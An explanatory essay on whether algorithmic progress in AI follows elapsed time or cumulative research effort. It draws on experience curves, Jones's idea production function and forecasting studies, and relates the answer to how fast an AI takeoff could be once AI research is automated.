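# Does algorithmic progress in AI follow elapsed time or cumulative research effort?

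## What it means for progress to follow time or effort

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods and data behind AI systems, as opposed to the chips that run them. It lets developers match last year's performance with less computation. Most people who study the subject agree that this progress is fast. They agree much less about why, including whether it comes at a certain rate per year, largely regardless of how much research is done, or at a certain rate per unit of research. The two views give similar accounts of the past but different predictions of what would happen if the amount of research suddenly jumped, as many researchers expect it to once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

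### Training computation and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train a language model by running arithmetic operations over text and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers. The total number of operations is the training computation, and using more of it is one way to get a better model. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, as Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The other way is to improve the software, which here means everything except the hardware, including the model's structure, the training procedure, the choice of data, and techniques for getting more out of a finished model.

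Suppose reaching a given test score once took 100 units of training computation and now takes 33. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, has roughly tripled. A developer can now reach the same score with less computation, or use the full 100 units with the new methods and get a model about as good as the old methods would have produced with 300. That 300 is the *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with the efficiency of the old methods set to 1. If the developer also doubles the training computation, effective compute rises to 600. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses the same measure. It is useful because it puts better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms on one scale.

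This scale is cruder than it looks, and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, lists several problems with it in a February 2026 essay. Much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data, which raises efficiency as a better algorithm would because the definition counts only computation, so "algorithmic" is a bit of a misnomer. A single multiplier is also accurate only if a new method saves the same proportion whatever the size of the training run, but the threefold saving in the example might be twofold in a small run and tenfold in a huge one. A further problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. This can greatly reduce the computation needed to reach an old level of performance, but it does not let the developer reach a new level on the same budget, because the large model has to exist first.

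*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the required computation halves about every eight months. At that rate, the fall from 100 units to 33 takes a little over a year. This was the pace while a growing number of people worked on the algorithms, but "halves every eight months" is easy to misread as a law about time.

### Moore's chips and Wright's aircraft

The idea that a technology improves on a schedule goes back to Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling roughly every year, and he projected 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

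Later writers turned this observation about chips into a general hypothesis about technology. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) states it as an exponential fall in cost over time. In the strong reading the paper describes, progress "depends on time rather than controllable factors such as research and development". Under this kind of rule, a *time-indexed law*, the technology improves by a constant percentage per year regardless of effort.

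Moore himself did not claim anything so strong. He wrote that no fundamental barrier limited the share of working chips a factory could get from a wafer, and that "only the engineering effort is needed". In 1975 he attributed the trend partly to "circuit and device cleverness", which also takes effort. The time-indexed law is therefore best read as a claim that extra effort, within the range anyone is likely to try, would not have made the doublings come sooner. This could be true if, for example, each advance has to wait until the previous one has been built and understood, and adding more people doesn't shorten the wait.

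The rival idea is older and comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. If the tenth aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the twentieth takes about 800 and the fortieth about 640, whether the factory reaches its fortieth aircraft in one year or five. Under a *cumulative law* like this one, each doubling of accumulated production, or effort, brings the same percentage improvement. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, note that researchers have since found the pattern in many products, and they use the name "Wright's law" partly to avoid assuming a cause.

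Wright had several causes in mind, which Mishina quotes in *Learning by New Experiences*: workers become more proficient, fewer design changes disconcert them, the time spent setting up machines spreads over more aircraft, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Some of these are learning, and some are benefits of a large factory. Mishina also suspects that Wright didn't much care whether his horizontal axis stood for cumulative output or the rate of output. Wright was trying to estimate the cost of the Nth aircraft, using data on fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Later researchers settled on accumulated experience as the thing that matters.

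The literature on learning by doing also considered elapsed time. Mishina notes that if learning depends on experience, cumulative output is only one possible proxy for it, and some economists used elapsed time instead. He calls that version "learning by thinking" and says it makes sense if whatever prompts the learning is unrelated to production. The question about AI descends from this choice between output and time, although what counts as "doing" in AI needs some interpretation.

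### What an algorithm has in place of production

Cumulative production is easy to count for aircraft, but it has no obvious equivalent for algorithms. Once someone has written a method down, anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing, and further copies teach people little about how to train the next model more cheaply. Possible measures include the number of models trained, the number of papers published, and the total computation used for training. Choosing among them requires knowing why people plotted progress against cumulative production in the first place.

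*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning for linking progress to cumulative production. Cumulative production measures experience with a technology, and people with more experience make improvements that lower its cost. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for the level of effort invested. For algorithms this proxy is mostly unnecessary, because the effort consists of research to improve them, and one can try to measure that research directly. Even in manufacturing, cumulative production may lower costs partly through research. Lafond and colleagues mention an argument that firms that have produced more also expect to produce more in the future, which gives them more reason to spend on research and development.

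Research effort in AI has three main ingredients. The most familiar is the people who think up changes to training methods, write the code and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of this work too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists one sign of this from July 2026: contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

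The remaining input to research is computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power used to train a finished model. To test an idea, a researcher has to train models with and without it, and small tests may mislead. Epoch AI's Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips therefore amount to less than ten times the research effort, and how much less is one of the more contested points in the debate.

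Research effort is a quantity per year, and cumulative research effort is the running total so far. A cumulative law relates progress to that total. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the total matters because today's technology builds on all the work that went before it. Doubling a laboratory's staff therefore doesn't immediately make its algorithms twice as good. It makes the total grow faster, since 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

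### If effort rose tenfold tomorrow

Suppose a field has accumulated the equivalent of five years' work at its current rate. Its research effort then suddenly rises tenfold, with ten times the labour (human or AI) and ten times the computing power for experiments.

If algorithmic progress depends only on elapsed time, extra research effort does not change its pace. For example, if algorithmic efficiency was going to triple over the next year, it still triples in that year when more effort is added.

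Under a cumulative law, the pace of progress depends on how long the running total of effort takes to double. At the old rate, doubling would have taken five years. At the new rate it takes six months, so the field makes the same improvement in six months instead of five years. The next doubling requires twice as much work and takes a year, and the one after that takes two years. Effort therefore has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

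Progress could easily depend on both time and effort. Ten teams working at once may speed up progress by less than ten times, because they duplicate one another's results or all have to wait for the same slow training run. Someone who thinks ten teams would speed it up by a factor of 1.2 believes, for practical purposes, something close to the view that progress follows time.

The distinction between time and effort would matter little if effort always grew at a steady percentage. Cumulative effort would then grow steadily too, and a law based on it would yield the same smooth yearly improvement as one based on time. Lafond and colleagues point out that, for technologies in general, extrapolating over time is simpler and works just as well for business as usual. They add that forecasters can also use Wright's law to estimate the effect of deliberately changing the amount of experience, provided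 that experience causes the improvement. Handing AI research over to AI would be a very large departure from business as usual.

### AI research by AI, and takeoff

So far, AI research effort has grown mainly because companies hired people and bought chips. If AI systems could do the whole job, effort would also grow as those systems improved. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more cognitive labour for AI research, which brings more software progress and so better AI. Tenfold may be an underestimate. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that soon after full automation it would be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Full automation has not arrived. When Epoch AI examined the question in October 2026, in *Can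 AI automate AI R&D yet?*, its answer was "not yet".

What might follow is usually called *takeoff*, which LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines as the process by which AI goes from some threshold, often roughly human ability, to superintelligence capable of controlling the fate of civilisation. The speed of takeoff is how long this takes. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, traces that measure to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and reasonably objects that both endpoints are vague. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Because these definitions differ, comparing forecasts requires checking which one each forecaster uses.

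In a *software-only takeoff*, progress accelerates through better algorithms while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Cotra describes a "slow" view of takeoff on Planned Obsolescence, in which AI still improves AI in a feedback loop, but the loop gets going only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. A software-only takeoff could be much quicker because it doesn't require building factories, but it depends entirely on how much research effort improves algorithms.

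Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report was that AI would go from matching human professionals at essentially all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason was that such AI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, when algorithmic efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year. This forecast depends on research effort driving progress. If progress followed elapsed time instead, efficiency would still double only about once a year, even with a million AI researchers. That is close to the "no takeoff" scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where past AI progress does nothing to speed up future progress and the field advances at a constant rate.

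If progress follows cumulative research effort, a software-only takeoff is possible but not guaranteed. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, so AI systems have to improve fast enough to supply that work. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with human population, where more people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. In their account, this kind of acceleration happens if doubling the cumulative input more than doubles the output. If algorithmic efficiency falls short of this, automating research still speeds up progress at first, but the pace then slows as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

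## Theory: how the two laws differ and why data seldom separate them

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, in units that make A equal to 1 at the start of the record. The time-indexed law is

A = exp(gt)

where t is the number of years elapsed and g is a constant growth rate. If efficiency doubles every eight months, g is about 1, which means a factor of 2.7 each year. The cumulative law is

A = X^b

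where X is cumulative research effort and the exponent b fixes what a doubling of X is worth. Doubling X multiplies A by 2^b. For Wright's 20 percent rule, b is about 0.32.

Log A rises linearly with the date under the time-indexed law and with log X under the cumulative law. Plotting the data both ways seldom shows which law fits better, because both plots usually look straight, which follows from a few lines of algebra.

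### Sahal's equivalence

Suppose research effort R grows exponentially at rate n, so that R(t) = R₀ · exp(nt). To get cumulative effort, add up everything from the distant past to the present:

X(t) = R₀ · exp(nt) / n = R(t) / n

The running total therefore grows at the same rate n as the yearly effort, and it always equals 1/n years' worth of current effort. Putting this into the cumulative law gives

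A = (R₀/n)^b · exp(bnt)

The bracket is a constant, which leaves a time-indexed law with g = bn. If effort grows at a rate of 0.5 a year (about 65 percent annually) and b is 2, efficiency grows at a rate of 1 a year. A plot of efficiency against time will then look like Moore's law, even though, by construction, efficiency does not depend directly on time.

Lafond and colleagues credit Sahal with first pointing this out, in 1979. Conversely, if a technology improves exponentially at rate g while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate n, a plot of one against the other will show Wright's law with exponent g/n, whatever the cause of the improvement.

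The identity fits real data well. Lafond and colleagues separately estimated the trend in cost, the trend in cumulative production and the Wright exponent for each of 51 products. Transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, so Sahal's ratio gives an exponent of 0.86, close to the direct estimate of 0.85. For solar panels, the ratio and the direct estimate were both 0.38.

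The derivation assumes that effort has been growing at rate n forever. This is false of any real field, but the error shrinks as effort accumulates. If a field starts from nothing and its effort grows at 0.5 a year, then after five years its running total is growing at about 0.54 a year, already close to the limit of 0.5. Statisticians also tend to build the assumption into the data. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing early production by assuming that it had grown at the same average rate as the production they could observe. They had no better option for most products, but this makes the start of each cumulative series look more exponential than it may have been.

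### Why a running total is too smooth

Real research effort doesn't grow at a perfectly steady rate. It varies with recessions, funding booms and years when a field goes out of fashion, and this variation might help distinguish the two laws. If progress follows cumulative effort, it should slow a little after a year of unusually low effort.

The two laws are hard to separate because a large change in one year's effort can make a much smaller change in the cumulative total. A field with 100 units of past effort might be on track to add 30 this year. If a crisis cuts the year's effort by 50 percent, the cumulative total is 115 instead of 130, which is less than 12 percent lower.

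Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this damping. If production grows at an average rate q with random fluctuations, the variance of yearly growth in *cumulative* production is roughly tanh(q/2) times the variance of yearly growth in production. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between 0 and 1 for positive growth rates. At a growth rate of 0.1 a year, the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is about 22 percent of the standard deviation of growth in production. At 0.5 a year it is about half, because recent years make up more of the total. Primary magnesium, one of the more erratic products in their data, had a standard deviation of 0.63 for yearly growth in production and 0.21 for yearly growth in cumulative production. For beer, the figures were 0.09 and 0.016.

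So the cumulative series looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic plot even when the yearly series does not, which makes it hard to distinguish from elapsed time. Better forecasting methods don't solve this problem. Lafond and colleagues show that when experience grows at a constant rate, the expected squared error of a forecast is the same under both laws and proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data used for the forecast. Even if Wright's law is true, it forecasts better only when the growth of experience fluctuates a lot, because the fluctuations let the forecaster estimate the exponent more precisely.

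### The regression that fails

The laws could also both be partly right. The natural way to allow for this is to let efficiency depend on time and on cumulative effort together and have a regression apportion the credit:

log A = constant + at + b · log X

Here a is the growth that would occur regardless of effort, and b is the effect of accumulated effort. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) use the equivalent equation for production costs, which they take from the economist William Nordhaus.

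Now let effort grow steadily at rate n. Then log X is itself a constant plus nt, and the equation collapses to

log A = constant + (a + bn) · t

The data determine only the sum a + bn, not the separate values of a and b. Suppose a field's effort grows at n = 0.5 a year and its efficiency grows at 1 a year. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the pure time-indexed law, setting a = 0 and b = 2 gives the pure cumulative law, and setting a = 0.5 and b = 1 attributes half the growth to time and half to cumulative effort. All three give exactly the same fit to the data.

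The models, which no historical plot could tell apart, make very different predictions as soon as effort jumps. Suppose effort rises tenfold overnight and stays there for a year. The running total was worth two years of the old effort (1/n, with n = 0.5), so it grows from 2 to 12, a factor of 6. Efficiency improves that year by the usual factor of 2.7 in the pure time-indexed case, by about 10 in the even split, and by 36 in the pure cumulative case.

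Actual series are never perfectly exponential, so a computer will return estimates of a and b, but they are of little use. When two explanatory variables move almost in step, which statisticians call multicollinearity, the estimates remain unbiased, but their margins of error become very large and small changes in the model can change them substantially. The wartime paper by Lafond and colleagues gives examples. In a study of renewable energy technologies, adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. In a study of defects at a car plant, the estimated effects of time and experience had opposite signs in the weekly data, and the problem went away only when the researchers used the larger daily dataset.

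Cumulative production may lower costs, but falling costs also raise cumulative production, because people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus's model shows how this can mislead. If costs fall by 10 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production, and demand grows by 10 percent a year on its own plus 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, then production grows by 20 percent a year. A regression of cost on cumulative production then gives an exponent of 0.5, so each doubling of cumulative production appears to cut costs by 29 percent, even though production has no effect on them. Similarly, better AI models attract money, which pays for more research.

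### An equation that contains both laws

Economists who study research have a more general formula, the *idea production function*, and it is useful here because each law turns out to be a special case of it. It goes back to Jones (1995), who was trying to repair an earlier family of growth models. In those models more research meant permanently faster growth, and the record of the industrialised countries did not bear that out. In the notation of this subject, Jones's equation is

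dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the improvement in efficiency per year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The *parallelisation exponent* λ determines how much more progress a field makes in a year when more research is done at the same time. Ten times the effort yields ten times the progress if λ is 1, but only about 3.2 times if λ is 0.5. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", since researchers duplicate one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a statistical review that combined many earlier estimates and found the loss to be fairly strong in research generally.

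The exponent β is the *diminishing-returns exponent*. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role clearer:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

As efficiency rises, the percentage gain from the same effort shrinks if β is positive and stays constant if β is 0.

To recover Wright's law, move everything with A in it to one side and integrate over time, as Erdil and colleagues do. The result, for positive β, is

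A^β = A₀^β + βθ · (running total of R^λ)

where A₀ is the efficiency at the start. Set λ = 1, and the running total is simply cumulative research effort. Once efficiency has risen well above its starting level, the A₀ term hardly matters, and

A ≈ (βθX)^(1/β)

This is the cumulative law with exponent b = 1/β. A field with β = 0.5 has b = 2, so each doubling of cumulative effort quadruples efficiency.

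When λ is below 1, the running total adds up each year's effort raised to the power λ, so it depends on how the work is spread over time. If λ is 0.5, a hundred people working for one year add 10 to the total, while one person working for a hundred years adds 100. Elapsed time therefore affects the total even though the equation contains no time trend.

One more quantity follows from the formula. Suppose effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, n and g. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ · A^(−β) stays constant, which requires λn = βg. Hence

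r = g/n = λ/β

This is the *return to research*, the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that goes with one percent growth in research effort over the long run. It is Sahal's ratio again. In a steadily growing field, a plot of efficiency against cumulative effort has slope r whether λ is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, provided β changes in proportion. We can therefore estimate r fairly precisely from a well-measured experience curve and still not know λ or β.

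### Where the time-indexed law sits

The time-indexed law, in which efficiency improves by a constant percentage each year regardless of effort, requires both λ = 0 and β = 0. The equation is then dA/dt = θA, whose solution is exponential. If only λ is 0, extra effort still does nothing, but the running total of R^λ is just the number of years elapsed. Efficiency then grows as a power of elapsed time, and its percentage growth slows. Erdil and colleagues note in a footnote that models in which growth comes from outside correspond to β = λ = 0.

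A range of cases lies between and around the two laws:

| λ | β | How efficiency behaves | Pace just after a tenfold jump in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Constant percentage growth per year (time-indexed law) | Unchanged |
| 0 | 0.5 | Grows as the square of elapsed time, so percentage growth slows | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Follows a running total that discounts simultaneous effort; r = 2 | 3.2 times faster |
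| 1 | 0.5 | Grows as the square of cumulative effort (cumulative law); r = 2 | 10 times faster |
| 1 | 0 | Each unit of effort brings the same percentage gain | 10 times faster |

The two rows with r = 2 would have produced identical histories in a field whose effort had always grown steadily. With even smaller exponents, λ = 0.08 and β = 0.04, r is still 2, but a tenfold jump in effort speeds progress up by only about a fifth. As both exponents shrink towards zero with r fixed, the immediate response to new effort vanishes and the eventual benefit takes longer and longer to appear. The time-indexed law is the limiting case. The disagreement over AI is therefore largely about how big λ and β are, and someone who is confident about r may still have very little idea what a sudden jump in effort would do.

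In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's equation to algorithmic efficiency, and their analysis suggests a reason to doubt a pure time-indexed law. If research effort stays constant, percentage growth falls toward zero when β is above 0 and accelerates when β is below 0 (each advance makes the next one easier). Steady exponential growth needs β to be exactly 0, which they call a "knife-edge", and it would be a strange coincidence for a field to have exactly that value. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that nothing outside the field is growing. They also don't assume that the exponents stay constant, which seems wise, so values fitted to the past may not hold after a large change.

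The data have not settled whether progress follows elapsed time or research effort. Erdil and colleagues propose using a measure of research input for prediction only if it at least lets an analyst reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that input has no effect. They report that often no available measure improves the fit significantly. Effort may still matter, because a poor measure of it would give the same result, as would a short or smooth record.

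### Why progress might follow accumulated effort

If the record can't decide, it is reasonable to ask which law has the more believable mechanism behind it.

Kenneth Arrow made the classic argument for accumulation. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Robert Solow and other growth economists of the 1950s had treated technological progress as a function of time that came from outside their models, much like Moore's law. Arrow objected in 1962 that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse for practical purposes, that a government can't adjust them. He reviewed theories of learning and concluded that people learn from solving *new* problems and gain little from repeating old ones. This describes research better than assembly-line work, but it doesn't explain why the curve should be a power law.

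A theory of search predicts that progress depends on the number of attempts. Muth, in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), supposes that people improve a process by random search among a fixed population of possibilities, keeping the best one found so far. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a simple version of the argument. Each attempt produces a method whose cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the current best cost is c, a new attempt has probability c of beating it, and when it does, the new cost is on average half the old one. The expected reduction per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. As costs fall, improvements become both rarer and smaller in absolute terms, and cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. The exact average after N attempts is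 1/(1 + N), so 9 attempts bring the average cost down to a tenth and 99 bring it down to a hundredth.

Here N is the number of attempts, regardless of how many years they take. The order of the attempts doesn't matter either, and a hundred people making one attempt each do as well as one person making a hundred. This corresponds to λ = 1 in Jones's equation.

McNerney and colleagues then make the technology more realistic by giving it many components that depend on one another. Their example of a component is the step "move a box across a room", which a factory might first carry out with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component forces changes in others. In the model, each attempt picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and for everything that depends on it, d components in all, and keeps the change only if the total cost of the group falls. The more components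 a change disturbs, the less likely the whole group is to come out cheaper. Cost then falls as a power of the number of attempts, with exponent

b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find improvements to a single component. The total number of components makes no difference to this exponent; what matters is how tangled they are. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 20 percent, the same as Wright's figure.

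This matches the integrated form of Jones's equation, with β = γd. Rewriting the model in terms of efficiency (the inverse of cost) gives Jones's equation with λ = 1, so the design complexity of a technology is one possible source of its diminishing returns. The model also predicts steady improvement if the components are about equally interconnected. If one component depends on a particularly difficult group of others, it becomes a bottleneck, and costs fall in sudden drops separated by long waits.

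These models are attractive because they derive the power law, whereas Arrow simply assumed that experience helps. But they rely on two strong assumptions. The first is that researchers draw possibilities at random, which they don't. The second, more serious one is that the population of possibilities is fixed. The models therefore leave out discoveries in other fields that change what is available to try, which are the main reason to think that time might matter separately from effort.

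### Why progress might follow the calendar

Every field relies partly on research done elsewhere. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer include a time trend in their equation to represent improvements that do not depend on experience with the product, such as knowledge spilling over from other industries or a country's institutions getting better. If these gains arrive at a steady percentage rate, they lower costs exponentially with time, and the makers of a single product cannot change that part of the trend.

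Spillovers are a plausible explanation, but they support a weaker claim than the time-indexed law seems to make. The knowledge that spills over still comes from research effort, and its effect is attributed to time only because X omits that effort. A small AI company that learns from everyone else's papers may improve at a rate it does not control, even though progress across the field still depends on the field's total research. Whether progress appears to follow time therefore depends partly on whose effort the analyst counts. Erdil and colleagues face this problem when they measure research on a particular kind of software, because a narrow count of inputs misses spillovers from neighbouring fields and a broad count includes a lot of work that may be irrelevant.

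A better argument for a true time-indexed law relies on steps that nobody can speed up. Suppose each advance needs a three-month experiment, and researchers can't design the next experiment until they see the result of the last. The field completes four experiments a year, whether it has ten researchers or ten thousand. If each experiment improves efficiency by 28 percent, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 each year, as in the examples above.

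If the experiments couldn't be hurried but each brought a smaller percentage gain than the one before, progress would depend on elapsed time without being exponential, as in the second row of the table. A wait therefore explains λ = 0 but not β = 0. Some researchers could also run different chains of experiments side by side, or find a test that takes only a week, which would raise λ somewhat above 0. Waiting times seem a good reason to expect a low λ, but not a λ of exactly 0.

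There is some evidence of exponential progress without exponential growth in effort. Lafond and colleagues (2017) mention work by Christopher Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though patenting had not grown exponentially. A time-indexed law predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if patents were a bad measure of the relevant effort.

In *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, Solow later proposed a mixture of continuous improvement, which depends on how much firms invest in new equipment, and separate innovations, which arrive at random and suddenly cut labour requirements. Over many years, innovations that arrive independently of effort would average out to a time trend, while continuous improvement would appear as an effect of accumulation. Both a and b would then be positive in the regression, and the practical issue would be their relative size.

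### What would break the tie

Because steady growth in research effort makes the two laws hard to separate, distinguishing them requires a sharp change in that growth. If the growth rate of effort slipped from 0.5 to 0.45 a year, the cumulative law would eventually predict progress one tenth slower, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide. If effort stopped growing altogether, the growth rate of cumulative effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 a year within two years. The rate of progress would then have halved under the cumulative law but stayed the same under the time-indexed law. A sudden stop in the growth of effort is therefore as informative as a sudden surge.

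The change in effort should also have a cause other than the research's own progress. If a laboratory expands because its research is going unusually well, rapid progress afterward is weak evidence that the added effort caused it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied the Second World War for this reason, since battlefield needs rather than falling costs drove orders for weapons up and then down again. The measure of effort also has to include computing for experiments as well as people, because an analyst who mistakes a jump in headcount for an equal jump in R will underestimate λ.

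After a clean jump in research effort, the timing of the response can separate λ and β, which are hard to tell apart when effort grows smoothly. The speed-up in the first weeks depends only on λ, because A has hardly had time to change. If effort stays at its new level, how quickly the speed-up fades depends on β. Annual data may be too coarse to show these differences. In the running example, with r = 2, a tenfold jump in effort improves efficiency about tenfold over the following year, both with λ = 0.5 and with the even split between a time trend and cumulative effort. Immediately after the jump, however, progress is 3.2 times its old pace with λ = 0.5 and 5.5 times with the even split.

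## Forecasting tests across many technologies

Two laws that fit past data about equally well can still give different forecasts, so researchers have tested which forecasts better. They use *hindcasting*, which means fitting each law only to data up to a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. Repeating this from many starting years, for dozens of products, gives thousands of forecasts to score. In the largest of these tests, the time-indexed and cumulative laws performed almost equally well.

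### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected every series they could find that recorded a technology's unit cost and yearly production for at least ten consecutive years. This gave them 62 series, 10 to 39 years long, covering chemicals, hardware, energy and a few other products. They measured progress as the fall in inflation-adjusted unit cost. They admit this measure is crude, because a modern transistor is a very different product from an early one.

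They tested six formulas, including Moore's law, Wright's law and a version of Wright's law that leaves out the current year's production. Goddard's formula makes cost depend only on the current year's production, so it accounts for economies of scale but not for learning from past output. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula combines the current year's production with the earlier total. Nordhaus's equation uses both elapsed time and cumulative production.

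For each starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year of the series. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so predicting double the true cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half. The formulas that depend on production need production figures for the forecast year, which are already known in a test on past data but which a real forecaster would have to predict.

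The analysis had to account for errors growing with the length of the forecast and tending to be correlated between forecasts from neighbouring years. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error rises roughly linearly with the number of years ahead. They gave each formula its own line, let each technology deviate from it, and fitted the whole model to 37,745 errors.

The lines were close together, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. If the logarithms are base 10, as in the paper's error plots, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law just behind. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster with the horizon, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5 percent level. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies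 as between formulas.

Goddard's formula did significantly worse than the others at short horizons. Past production therefore carries some information that the current year's production doesn't, which mildly supports learning over factory size as the explanation. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise. Nordhaus's equation fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is discouraging because it is the only one of the six formulas that tries to separate the effects of time and cumulative production.

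The near-tie between Moore's and Wright's laws is less surprising because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. Nagy and colleagues say their database had too few exceptions to separate the two laws. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because it assumes a constant percentage improvement each year, while information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

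### Error bars that widen with the horizon

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through the past and treated each year's departure from it as a separate accident. If a shortage of raw materials makes solar panels expensive one year, this approach expects the price to return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

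y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative for an improving technology) and n is a random shock. Each forecast starts from the latest cost, and a shock shifts the whole path that follows. They report that this gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The model also gives error bars in advance. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is τ + τ²/m, the formula already given. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the drift. With five past changes, the expected squared error is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, of which 20 comes from error in estimating the drift. With 33 past changes, the ten-year figure falls to 13.

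Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five past yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, apparently because shocks are correlated from year to year, with good years tending to follow good years. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, reduced the errors about as much as it should if each technology's drift stays constant.

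That is good evidence that trends in improving technologies persist, although the selection makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through the record couldn't have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. Even among the rest, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

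Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. In Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit, the standard deviation of the yearly change is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Algorithmic efficiency growing at a rate of 1 a year would improve slightly faster than their fastest series, DNA sequencing at 0.84. Extending the line to that rate gives a standard deviation of 0.78, so efficiency could easily grow by a factor of 1.2 to 6 in an ordinary year. Nobody has shown that algorithms follow this pattern. If they do, one unusually good year after a surge in research effort would be weak evidence that the effort caused it.

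This test used no production data, so it can't show that time predicts progress better than effort does. Lafond and colleagues made that comparison by building the same kind of model for Wright's law, in which the yearly change in log cost is proportional to the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production hadn't grown. They then put the errors from both laws on the same scale.

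In the vast majority of cases, both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly better overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues put little weight on the difference. They had also given Wright's law the true future production. Someone forecasting for a given date would have to forecast production too, and the added error could easily erase such a small advantage.

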